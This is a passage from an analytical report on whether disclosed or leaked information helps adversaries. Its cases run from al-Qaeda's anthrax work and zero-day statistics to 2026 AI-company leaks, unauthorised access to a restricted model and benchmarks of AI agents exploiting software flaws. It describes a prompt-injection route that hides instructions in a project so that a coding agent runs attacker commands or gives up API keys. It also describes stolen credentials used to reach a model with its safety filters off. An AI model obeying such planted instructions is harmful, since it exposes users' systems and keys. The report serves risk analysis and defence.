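He did not name the warnings he had in mind. Pita and Gunaratna suggest a television appearance in November 1997 by William Cohen, the US defence secretary, who held up a five-pound bag of sugar and claimed that the same amount of anthrax could kill half of Washington's population. Searchers in Afghanistan allegedly found a photograph of the scene. George Tenet, a former CIA director, instead traced al-Qaeda's interest to the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway by the cult Aum Shinrikyo. Al-Qaeda's wider interest in weapons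 of mass destruction did not depend on Cohen. According to *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2025), the group paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan in the 1990s. The message is therefore strong evidence of what al-Zawahiri thought had drawn him to one class of weapon, but it does not show that al-Qaeda would otherwise have ignored it.

The group gained little after that. It started work in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, and al-Zawahiri thought finding a specialist would be the fastest and cheapest way forward. He found Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani microbiologist, who travelled to Europe but reported that he could not obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor, Yazid Sufaat, had only a bachelor's degree and spent several months at a laboratory near Kandahar before the American invasion ended the work.

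Accounts differ on how far Sufaat got. Harmouch writes that Sufaat and Ahmed obtained anthrax strains and that only the invasion stopped them, and the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, calls the project sophisticated. The US WMD Commission found in *Al-Qa'ida in Afghanistan* (2005) that the biological programme was further along than intelligence analysts had believed. It mentioned reports that al-Qaeda had isolated a dangerous agent, but questioned their reliability. It agreed with the earlier judgement that the group had limited ability to cause mass casualties. General Tommy Franks, the American commander, said in February 2002 that his forces had examined more than 110 sites and found no evidence that the group had made a chemical or biological weapon.

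Aum Shinrikyo had much more money and still failed with anthrax. It obtained only a harmless strain used for vaccines, and in 1993 it sprayed this from a Tokyo building in a liquid too thick to spread. A group can learn from a warning what to look for, but both groups lacked materials and skill. A calculation of the added risk should also account for any support the warnings won for American defences.

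### Software vulnerabilities

Software is the one field where researchers can count attacks before and after a disclosure. The best-known count is of zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before the public knows about it. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) described a study, first presented in 2012, that used data from 11 million computers protected by the security company Symantec. They identified malicious files that exploited publicly known flaws, then searched old download records to see when each file had first appeared.

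Bilge and Dumitras found 18 flaws that attackers had used for an average of 312 days before disclosure. For 15 of the 18, those attacks hit fewer than 1,000 computers in the data. After disclosure, the number of different malicious files exploiting a flaw rose by between 183 and 85,000 a day. Bilge and Dumitras summarised this as an increase in attack volume of up to 100,000 times.

That figure probably overstates the effect of disclosure. It is a count of files rather than victims, and criminals often repackage the same attack to get past antivirus software. Bilge and Dumitras doubted that repackaging could explain the whole increase, and thought other criminals were reusing attacks that had already worked. But disclosure also lets security companies write signatures, the patterns antivirus software uses to recognise an attack, so they start to detect attacks they would previously have missed.

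Disclosure also prompts the software's maker to issue a patch, so attacks can do less total harm even as they become more common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals make 100 attempts a day on a secret flaw and all of them succeed. After disclosure, they make 10,000 a day. If patches and antivirus software stop 99.5% of them, 50 succeed, half as many as before. If they stop only 90%, 1,000 succeed.

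Attacks can also lead to disclosures, because a company may discover a flaw by noticing that somebody is attacking it. GreyNoise's *The internet changes before the advisory drops* analysed 103 days of traffic aimed at network equipment from 18 manufacturers. Of 104 surges in activity, 68 came before the disclosure of a flaw in the same manufacturer's products, by a median of 11 days. Activity aimed at Cisco equipment began to surge 39 days before Cisco disclosed a severe flaw. Cybersecurity Dive reported that fewer internet addresses were generating more of this traffic as the disclosure approached, which GreyNoise took as a shift from broad scanning to attacks on chosen targets. GreyNoise matched surges to manufacturers rather than to specific flaws, so some surges may have been unrelated to the flaw that followed.

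Attackers have also become much faster. ProjectDiscovery's *The vulnerability curve bent with the AI curve* cites figures from the security company Mandiant on the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its first known exploitation. That time fell from 63 days in 2018–2019 to 5 days in 2023 and about minus 7 days in 2025, meaning that exploitation began, on average, about a week before disclosure.

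Attackers may still need disclosures. Bright Defense's *80+ Zero-Day Exploit Statistics* cites another company, VulnCheck, which found that 29% of the exploited flaws it tracked in 2025 were attacked on or before the day they were published, up from 24% in 2024. For the other 71%, the first evidence of an attack came later. The two companies use different data, but their figures are compatible because a few flaws exploited long before disclosure can pull the average time from disclosure to exploitation below zero.

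A typical flaw may behave quite differently from the ones in these studies, because a handful of vulnerabilities carry several orders of magnitude more risk than most (Allodi, 2018). Attackers can also learn from a vulnerability notice which product to examine and often what is wrong with it, so a notice resembles a leaked description of an AI company's software much more than an announcement that a model is good at mathematics.

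### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a language model that worked through problems at length before answering. It scored 74% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and that performance kept improving with more training and more time spent on each answer. It did not publish the training method. It also hid the model's full reasoning from customers, apart from a few published examples, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

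DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, previewed a similar model 69 days after OpenAI announced o1. On 20 January 2025 it released DeepSeek-R1, which roughly matched o1 in mathematics, and published the weights and a paper on the method. In the paper, DeepSeek credits o1 with first showing the value of longer reasoning, so the company had clearly paid attention to it, but the order of events does not prove that OpenAI's announcement gave DeepSeek the idea.

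DeepSeek, however, already had much of what it needed. Researchers had been publishing on step-by-step reasoning since 2022, and DeepSeek had described the reinforcement learning algorithm it used for R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared. The rest was fairly simple. The company took a strong model of its own, gave it problems with checkable answers and rewarded it for getting them right. An experimental version called R1-Zero, trained without worked examples of reasoning, improved from 16% to 71% on the same competition. Mark Chen, then OpenAI's chief research officer, publicly acknowledged that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

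DeepSeek also had to find out for itself which ideas did not work. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 searched through a tree of possible steps or learned from a second model that graded each step. DeepSeek tried both and reported that neither succeeded at scale. If OpenAI had disclosed its method, DeepSeek could probably have skipped those experiments.

In January 2025 OpenAI offered another explanation for part of DeepSeek's success, telling the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation. DeepSeek later denied training R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train R1's underlying model contained text those models had written. DeepSeek also applied its method to a model that Alibaba had released in June 2024, before o1 was public, and reported large gains there too. This is fairly good evidence that the method works without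 o1's outputs, although it doesn't rule out that R1 itself benefited somewhat from them.

DeepSeek most likely drew most of the method from its own work and published research, and learned from the announcement that the approach was worth a large investment. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released a comparable reasoning model on the same day as R1. This fits that account, but it also fits the possibility that several laboratories were about to develop such models without the announcement. Only internal records from before and after September 2024 could show how much DeepSeek changed its plans.

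DeepSeek's own publication had a more obvious effect. Within a week of the R1 paper, a group at the University of California, Berkeley reproduced the basic result for about $30 in a small model that learned to solve a number puzzle. The group had a written method to follow, whereas DeepSeek had only OpenAI's outline. The Berkeley group did not produce a rival to R1, which would have required a far stronger starting model.

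### How the cases were selected

People remember these cases because they had consequences or because records happened to survive. For example, Flerov wrote letters and Soviet archives later opened, and a looter sold al-Qaeda's computer. Adversaries would have had no reason to record disclosures they found useless, and good reason to keep quiet about any they used successfully. The missing cases could therefore make disclosures look either more or less dangerous than they are.

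A few striking examples don't show how often disclosures lead to harm. Three known cases of harm could come from 30 disclosures, a rate of one in ten, or from 30,000, a rate of one in ten thousand. Nobody has counted the disclosures in fields other than software.

Physicists in wartime Germany could see the same gap in foreign journals that Flerov had noticed, and German scientists had discovered fission. Yet the German project never grew beyond about 1,000 people. When the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked Werner Heisenberg in 1942 how much money he needed, Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer concluded the physicists were not serious.

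## Incidents in which information about AI models leaked

AI companies have leaked or lost non-weight information several times since 2023. The records of these incidents are much more recent than those of the wartime bomb projects, but sparser. Most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves or from unnamed people who spoke to journalists.

### The Mythos drafts

Anthropic publishes its blog with a content management system, a program that stores text and pictures and assembles them into web pages. In early 2026, this system made every uploaded file public unless the uploader marked it private, and Anthropic's staff had apparently forgotten to do so for some files. Anyone with some technical knowledge could retrieve these unpublished files without logging in.

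Fortune told Anthropic about the problem on 26 March 2026, and the company blocked access to the files the same day. Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Cambridge who examined the material at Fortune's request, counted close to 3,000 unpublished files (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*).

Most of the files were leftover images, banners and logos, but they included a draft blog post, with headings and a publication date, that announced Claude Mythos. The draft also used the name Capybara for a new class of models, larger and more expensive than Opus, which had been Anthropic's largest. Anthropic had finished training the model and reported "dramatically higher scores" than Claude Opus 4.6 on tests of programming, academic reasoning and cybersecurity.

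Nolan quoted the draft as calling the model "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic expected a wave of later models that would exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond. It therefore planned to release Mythos in stages, starting with organisations that could use it to strengthen their code. The model was also expensive to run and not ready for general release.

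The files included the description of the retreat for European chief executives. It called the guests Europe's most influential business leaders but named only Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The title of another file, an image, mentioned an employee's parental leave.

Anthropic blamed human error in configuring the system. A spokesperson said the files were early drafts that "did not involve our core infrastructure, AI systems, customer data, or security architecture". That fits everything Fortune found, so the leak gave nobody a direct way into Anthropic's computers. But the details about the retreat and the parental leave, which the statement didn't cover, could help someone approach Amodei or impersonate a colleague.

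On 7 April, 12 days after the leak, Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which contained far more about the model's abilities than the draft did. Attackers and defenders who read about the draft in the news therefore gained at most 12 days' notice. Shares in several cybersecurity companies fell the day after Fortune's report.

Nobody has publicly traced an attack to the leaked files. This is only weak evidence that nobody misused the document about the retreat, because anyone who used it to follow a guest would have had no reason to reveal their source.

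Other people may have found the files before Fortune did. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, found them independently of Pauwels. AI coding tools make such files easier to find because they can search public files and spot patterns in their names. Similar mistakes are common and often do little damage. In 2018, for example, Apple revealed the names of new iPhones in a public file hours before their launch.

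### The Claude Code source

On 31 March, five days after the Mythos leak, Anthropic published some of its software by mistake. Claude Code, its programming agent, runs on the customer's computer, where it reads files and executes commands, and it sends requests to a model on Anthropic's servers. Many developers installed it from npm, a public registry of software packages. The version released that day, 2.1.88, included a source map, a debugging file that links a compressed program to the readable code its programmers wrote. Anthropic's packaging tool created source maps by default, and nobody had configured it to exclude this one.

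Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, found the file and posted about it on X. The security company Zscaler reported that the code had about 513,000 lines in 1,906 files. People copied it within hours, and it spread to hundreds of public repositories, some of which other users copied tens of thousands of times. Anthropic sent legal notices to have copies removed, but too many people already had one. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) noted that this was the second such leak of Claude Code in just over a year.

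The leaked code showed how Claude Code instructs the model, when it asks the user for permission, and how it runs commands. It also contained 44 switches for turning features on or off, more than 20 of them for features Anthropic had not released. The leak did not include weights or user data. Customers already had the compressed version of the program, which is hard but not impossible to read, so the leak mostly saved attackers effort.

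Criminals exploited the leak within a day, without needing to understand the code. Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* describes pages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that offered the leaked source with "unlocked enterprise features". One page appeared near the top of Google's results for "leaked Claude Code". Visitors who downloaded the archive and ran the program inside it installed Vidar, which steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and GhostSocks, which lets criminals send internet traffic through the victim's computer.

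The same criminals had probably been running this scheme since February 2026. Trend Micro, a security company, found 38 archives that imitated more than 25 brands of software, including AI tools, trading bots and a voice changer, and all of them delivered the same malware. One earlier page had offered a fake copy of Claude Opus 4.6. Trend Micro concluded that the criminals needed the hype rather than Anthropic's code.

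The number of people who fell for the Claude Code version is hard to estimate. Trend Micro's *Claude Code Packaging Error Remains a Lure in an Active Campaign* (2026) recorded 533 downloads of the latest archive by 7 April. That figure excludes two earlier archives, which the criminals had already replaced and whose download counts nobody could recover. But not everyone who downloads a file runs it, and some of the downloads may have come from security researchers.

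The leak added fewer than 533 downloads, because the criminals would have attracted some without it. If they would have attracted 400 over the same period by imitating another product, for example, the leak added 133. The actual number is unknown because Trend Micro did not compare how well the different lures worked.

The leaked code could also help attackers find flaws. Trend Micro reports that somebody publicly disclosed a critical vulnerability in Claude Code within days of the leak, and takes this as evidence that people were analysing the code. The timing makes that plausible but does not prove that the discoverer needed the leak.

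Zscaler was also concerned about flaws that researchers had found before the leak. An attacker could use them to hide instructions in a software project, so that a developer who opened the project in Claude Code would unknowingly run the attacker's commands or give away an API key, the credential that lets a program use a model. Someone who has read the permission code can prepare such an attack more reliably. The attack would still require a developer to open the project in a vulnerable version of Claude Code, and neither Zscaler nor Trend Micro reported an attack that used the leaked code this way.

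Zscaler and Trend Micro seem to disagree about whether the leak exposed safeguards. Zscaler lists "safety pipelines" among the things that did not leak, while Trend Micro says the code reveals internal safety classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests or actions. They may be referring to different safeguards, since the leaked code controls what Claude Code is allowed to do on a customer's computer, while Anthropic runs other safeguards on its servers.

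Competitors could learn from the leak too. The code mentioned Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.8, both then unreleased, and an agent that would keep working in the background. It also mentioned Capybara, which gave anyone who had seen the Mythos drafts a second source for the name.

The leak also revealed that Claude Code interfered with distillation by adding descriptions of fake tools to its traffic, so that a rival who recorded the traffic would train a model on false information. A rival who knows about the fakes can remove them. By August, Anthropic was openly describing a defence that depends less on secrecy. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a smaller model shortens and rewrites the notes Claude produces between steps, so the customer never receives the original text. Knowing exactly how this works does not give a rival the text, although Anthropic describes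 its distillation defences as "not yet highly robust".

### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

Project Glasswing, the limited release of Mythos Preview that began on 7 April, included 11 named outside partners (Apple, Google and Microsoft among them) and about 40 other organisations. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In one early benefit of the programme, Mozilla used the model to find and patch 271 flaws in Firefox.

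The roughly 50 organisations include some of the largest companies in the world. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen".

The private group that gained access to Claude Mythos on launch day met on Discord, a chat service. It proved its access with screenshots and a live demonstration for Bloomberg's report of 21 April. One member worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The group combined this member's credentials with details from the Mercor breach.

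Other press accounts describe the method slightly differently. The Next Web article says the group guessed the address because it knew how Anthropic formatted the addresses of other models. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* says unauthorised users exploited shared accounts and API keys that belonged to companies hired to test security. At the time, Anthropic said only that it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and that it had no sign the activity had spread further.

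Anthropic gave more details of a similar incident in a risk report on 14 August. Someone outside the company tipped it off in April, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A few contractors at data-labelling companies, which pay people to rate or write training examples, had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. ai.rud.is adds that the flaw was in a data collection platform. The key worked for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had accessed model weights or customer data.

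These are probably two accounts of one event. Both involve contractors, a vendor's systems and several models in April 2026. The period also fits, since Bloomberg's report appeared exactly two weeks after the launch. Bloomberg's questions to Anthropic may have been the outside tip that alerted the company to the access, but none of the accounts identifies who sent the tip.

The press accounts and the risk report still conflict. The press accounts describe a contractor who lent or misused legitimate access, and a group that guessed an address with help from the Mercor data. The risk report describes several contractors who exploited a software flaw, and the summaries mention neither Discord nor Mercor. The contractors did evaluation or security testing according to the press, but data labelling according to the risk report.

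It is also unclear when the group's access ended. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote on 23 April, citing Bloomberg, that the group still had access. Anthropic says it contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it. Both can be true if Bloomberg described the situation before Anthropic acted and other outlets then repeated its report.

The contractors may have supplied the key while the Mercor data helped the group guess the model's name or address, which could explain most of the conflict. A program that uses an API normally has to specify a model, so someone with a stolen key still needs to know the right name. But Anthropic could also have had two incidents in one month. The risk report discusses the stolen key in its chapter on biological weapons because the contractors used Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic would have had less reason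 to discuss a separate incident there if the filters were on during it.

**How much the naming details helped.** In either version, the group needed a credential as well as the address. The naming details from Mercor seem to have shortened the search for the address but may not have been essential, because Anthropic announced the model's name that day and a contractor who worked with its other models might already have known the usual format.

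The March leak probably mattered even less. The group looked for unreleased models as a hobby, so its members may well have read about Mythos in Fortune, but they would have learned of it from the 7 April announcement anyway. Publicity may have made the model more attractive. Tim Mackey of Black Duck Software, a security company, told SiliconANGLE that Anthropic's marketing was "effectively a challenge" to outsiders to get in.

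An adversary could also have gained access without any leaked information. Roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through the companies that collected human feedback, and those companies, not Anthropic, vetted them. In a footnote to the risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of these companies, for example testing the models for weaknesses. That person would have had a legitimate credential, which is much more useful to an adversary than a good guess at an address.

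According to SiliconANGLE, the group's members avoided offensive tasks, reportedly so Anthropic wouldn't detect them. Anthropic reviewed the logs from the incident in the risk report and considered the risk low, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi (2026). The blogger agreed that biological weapons were an unlikely purpose and was more worried that someone had used the access for distillation.

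Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers hacking cases from December 2025 to August 2026. All of them involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious activity of this kind on Fable or Mythos. This evidence is useful but limited to what Anthropic could detect. The company learned about the contractors' access from an outsider, so other people may have had access that nobody reported. Lindner told Quiroz-Gutierrez that China must already have breached the model, but he inferred this from how easily the Discord group got in and had no direct evidence.

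### Internal messages at Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that outside researchers had got into some of its internal systems. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) reported that researchers at Cathedral used an AI agent to find the way in. The researchers reached data from the sales, human resources and IT systems, including meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and Slack messages. Anthropic said the researchers had not reached source code, weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

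The researchers reported their findings, and Anthropic, which had already detected some of the activity, shut off the access the same day. A hostile intruder could have used the private messages to impersonate staff, and a recruiter for a rival or a foreign intelligence service would benefit from knowing what an engineer earns.

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technologies. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Cade Metz reported the theft in The New York Times in July 2024, in *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets, Raising Fears That China Could, Too*, based on interviews with two people familiar with it.

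OpenAI's executives told employees about the theft at a meeting in April 2023 and also informed the board. They did not announce it publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, and they did not tell the FBI. The case has no court record, so outsiders cannot check that belief or find out exactly which discussions the hacker read.

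Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, later sent the board a memo arguing that the company was not doing enough to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI disagreed with his description of its security and said it had dealt with the incident before he joined.

The discussions could have been valuable to a competitor. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 with a technical report that left out the model's architecture, training data and training method. A forum where employees discussed these details would have been one of the few written sources on them. But a person working alone would have had to pass the information to a company able to use it, and nobody has shown publicly that this happened.

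### Documents stolen from Google

The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, is much better documented because it went to trial. According to the US Department of Justice, Ding took more than 2,000 pages of confidential information between May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described the data centres where Google trains and runs large AI models, including its specialised chips, the network equipment that connects them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

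According to the indictment, Ding copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his personal account. This kept Google from detecting the copying immediately. Google first questioned him about uploads in December 2023, about 19 months after he began.

While still employed at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and then founded another. He told potential investors that his company could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He also applied to a talent programme backed by the Shanghai government, and wrote that he wanted to help bring China's computing infrastructure to an international level. While he was in China, he had another employee scan his badge at a Google office in the United States to hide his absence.

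In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven counts of theft of trade secrets. Economic espionage means stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The verdict is strong evidence about what Ding took and why, but prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone had used the documents to build a supercomputer.

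To build one from the documents, Ding's company would also have needed money, experienced engineers and large numbers of advanced chips, which American export controls make difficult to buy in China. The designs could still have saved a well-funded company from repeating some of Google's expensive experiments. They would also have remained useful for years, because companies do not often redesign their data centres.

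Ding is the only person in these cases known to have taken technical documents in order to build a competing system. Even in his case, the public evidence is clearer about how he planned to use the information than about what anyone gained from it.

| What leaked | What an adversary still needed | What followed | How sure we are that the information mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos drafts and retreat plan, March 2026 | Access to the model, or people at the retreat | Cybersecurity shares fell; nobody has publicly traced an attack to the leak | Low: no sign that an attacker used it |
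| Claude Code source, March 2026 | For the lure, only publicity; for an attack through the code, a usable flaw and a victim | At least 533 downloads of a malicious archive; a critical flaw reported within days | High for the news of the leak as bait; low for the code itself |
| Naming details from Mercor, used in April 2026 | A contractor's credentials or an API key | About two weeks of access to Mythos Preview; no known cyberattack | Moderate: it probably shortened the search |
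| Anthropic's internal messages and staff data, October 2026 | A believable pretext and an employee to deceive or recruit | The researchers reported the problem and Anthropic closed the access | None so far: no known adversary obtained it |
| OpenAI's forum discussions, early 2023 | Chips, training data and engineers | OpenAI told its staff and board; no known use by a rival | Very low: the thief's later actions are unknown |
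| Google's data-centre documents, 2022–2023 | Chips, money and engineers | A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 | High that Ding valued it; low that anyone built a system with it |

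## Experiments on how much a description improves an attack

The group that reached Mythos Preview might have found its address without the details from Mercor, but nobody can replay the incident to check. Researchers can make this kind of comparison in a laboratory. They give an AI agent (a model that can use tools by itself) a program with a known flaw, vary what they tell it about the flaw, and count how often it succeeds.

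### Fifteen known vulnerabilities

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of this kind. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to exploit 15 vulnerabilities in open-source software, 14 of them from CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. It exploited 13 (87%) when given a public description of each flaw and one (7%) without the descriptions.

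The 87% figure is the share of flaws that the agent exploited at least once in five tries. A single try succeeded 40% of the time and cost $3.52 on average, so each success cost about $8.80. GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models exploited none of the flaws, even with the descriptions. This fits Shevlane and Dafoe's argument that knowledge is most useful to people who can apply it but could not have found it themselves.

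The descriptions seem to have helped GPT-4 exploit the flaws as well as find them. Without the descriptions, it identified the right flaw in five cases but could exploit only one of the five. With them, it failed on only two flaws in total, so it must have exploited at least two of the four it had identified but could not exploit without a description.

If the 15 flaws are treated as a random sample, the 95% confidence intervals for the agent's success rate are about 60% to 98% with a description and 0.2% to 32% without one. The intervals do not overlap, so the descriptions almost certainly helped this agent, but with so few flaws the size of the benefit is quite uncertain. The sample was also not random, because Fang and colleagues left out closed-source software and flaws they could not reproduce.

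The 7% figure is also out of date. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) covers a follow-up study in which teams of agents exploited flaws that nobody had described to them.

### CyberGym's four levels

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger test, built from 1,507 flaws in 188 software projects. Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which feeds programs random input to see what breaks, had found the flaws, and developers had since fixed them. To succeed, an agent must produce an input that triggers the flaw in the old version of the program but not in the repaired one. This proves that the agent has found the flaw, but a real attacker would usually have much more work to do before gaining control of a computer.

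Wang and colleagues defined four levels of information about each flaw, and tested GPT-4.1 at all four.

| Level | What the agent receives | GPT-4.1's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The program's source code before the repair | 3.5% |
| 1 | The same, plus a short description of the flaw | 9.4% |
| 2 | The same, plus a record of where the program crashed | 13.1% |
| 3 | The same, plus the repair and the repaired code | 17.1% |

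The median description has 24 words, and the median program has 387,491 lines of code. Giving the agent the description made it 2.7 times as likely to succeed. Adding the crash record and the repair nearly doubled its success rate again.

The level 0 score understates the agent's ability because it counts only the flaw the researchers had chosen, although the agent was free to look for any flaw. GPT-4.1's training data may also have included information about some of the flaws. Of 142 flaws disclosed after its training cutoff, the model reproduced five without a description and eight with one. This improvement is smaller than in the full set, but with so few successes the difference could easily be due to chance.

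Level 1 scores have risen sharply since then. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a post by the security company depthfirst, gives 17.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, the best single model when the benchmark launched, and 83.1% for Mythos Preview in April 2026. In August, TrendAI (2026), another security company, listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 84.5%, Claude Mythos 5 at 83.8% and its own system about 13 points higher.

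Part of the improvement comes from the software around the model, which gives it tools and organises its work. Tencent (2026) scored 84.0% using GLM-5.1 in its own multi-agent system. Zhipu AI, which developed the model, had scored 68.7% with it in Claude Code.

However, all these agents had the description. The public leaderboard kept by Wang and colleagues ranks only level 1 results, and depthfirst complains that companies mostly publish only those, so there is little recent data to compare with GPT-4.1's scores at the other levels. depthfirst also warns that the gap between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than real skill.

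### Whether stronger agents need the description less

The most direct evidence comes from a different benchmark, CVE-Bench, which contains 40 critical flaws in web applications. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on it with three increasingly sophisticated agent systems. The model and the flaws stayed the same.

| Agent system | Solved without flaw information | Solved with it | Difference |
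|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, a basic agent | 20 of 40 | 34 of 40 | 14 |
| OpenCode, a general programming agent | 26 of 40 | 35 of 40 | 9 |
| DoGNAVY-Exploit, a team of agents designed for this work | 39 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 1 |

The benefit of the description almost disappeared as the agent system improved. This is partly because an agent that already solves 39 of 40 tasks can gain only one more. Still, on these tasks, an attacker with good software and a freely available model hardly needs the description.

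CVE-Bench dates from 2025 and uses flaws that were already public, so GLM-5.2 may have learned about some of them in training. If so, it had some of the information even when the description was withheld. Factors other than a system's strength also affect how much a description helps. FailSafe SWARM, another system in the comparison, solved 62.5% of the tasks without the description and 70% with it, a smaller gain than OpenCode's, although it was no stronger than OpenCode.

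Experiments on larger programs had similar results, but the remaining benefit was larger. In *CyberGym-E2E*, Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) gave some agents an input that triggered a flaw, along with the crash record, and asked them to repair it. Other agents received only the program and had to find a flaw before repairing it. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 82.3% of tasks with the information and 19.2% without it, a gap of 63 percentage points. For its successor, Opus 4.6, the gap was 46 points. The gap also shrank by about 16 points between successive models from OpenAI and from Google. The newer models worked on a larger set of tasks, which may explain some of the change. Although repairing flaws is defenders' work, the results are relevant to attacks because attackers also have to find flaws.

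Shi and colleagues normally stopped each agent after $10 of model use. When they removed this limit for Opus 4.6, its success rate rose from 37.9% to 62.6% without the information, but only from 84.1% to 85.8% with it. An attacker can therefore partly make up for a missing description by paying for a longer search, as one would expect if descriptions mainly narrow the search.

The value of a description also depends on whether the attacker needs a particular flaw. With no description and no spending limit, Opus 4.6 triggered some flaw in 66.3% of tasks, but found and repaired the one the researchers intended in only 26.2%. On the original benchmark, where agents get a description, the same model reproduced the intended flaw in 67% of tasks, according to a web page of Claude results also titled *CyberGym*. The two benchmarks use different tasks and scoring, but a rough comparison suggests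 that a description still helps a lot when the attacker needs a specific flaw, and much less when any flaw will do.

Agents sometimes don't use the flaw they have been told about. In *ExploitGym* (2026), which tests whether agents can turn known flaws into working attacks, Opus 4.6 reached its goal in 36 tasks, but in 21 of them it did so without using the intended flaw.

An agent can also fail to produce a working attack even when it has a description of the flaw. ExploitGym gives agents a description and an input that triggers the flaw, which is more than most leaks would reveal. In the results listed by Wang, Guo and colleagues, the most successful model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced a working attack through the intended flaw in only 293 of 869 tasks (34%).

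### Small models shown the flawed code

In April 2026 the security company AISLE ran a test using software flaws that Anthropic had described in its announcement of Mythos Preview. Stanislav Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, showed eight small or inexpensive models the short pieces of code that contained two of these flaws, with some explanation of what the code was for (*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*).

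All eight models detected a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a widely used operating system, including one model that cost $0.11 per million tokens. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was much harder. One model worked out the whole problem and another worked out part of it, but most of the rest missed the essential point, and one answer described the code as "robust".

*Are Mythos Cyber Capabilities Overstated*, an essay on the debate that followed, objects that the models were told where to look and given hints. The essay is right that this removes most of the work. Fort acknowledges this too, and calls the results an upper bound on what the models could do in an unaided search.

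A later addition to the article shows why the search is so hard. After a reader pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code, Fort showed that code to seven of the models, most of them three times. They wrongly reported a flaw in 13 of 19 runs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program has 10,000 functions and one contains a serious flaw. A model that always recognises the flaw but raises a false alarm on 10% of the safe functions will report about 1,000 problems, which somebody has to check to find the real one. A leak that identifies the function makes that checking unnecessary.

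The test is therefore poor evidence that small models could have made Anthropic's discoveries, but it suggests that an attacker who learns from a leak which function contains an unpatched flaw may need only a very cheap model to understand it, at least if the flaw is simple. This supports Anthropic's decision to withhold details of unpatched flaws. The attacker would still have to build a working attack. Fort asked the models how they would do this, and some gave plausible answers, but they had no tools to test their ideas.

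Fort also didn't give the same models the whole program without hints, so the test cannot measure how much knowing the flaw's location helped. Testing both conditions would be easy and more informative than comparing small models with Mythos Preview, which had a different task.

AISLE has a commercial interest in the result, because it operates its own system for finding and repairing flaws, and Fort concluded that the system around a model matters more than the model. In the discussion under *Are Mythos Cyber Capabilities Overstated*, Fort called the tests on small models "toy experiments" and pointed instead to AISLE's record of finding flaws in real software. Fort claims in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that the company matches Mythos at finding such flaws. But AISLE published the full transcripts of its tests, so others can check what the models were told and how they answered.

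### Working out what a company withholds

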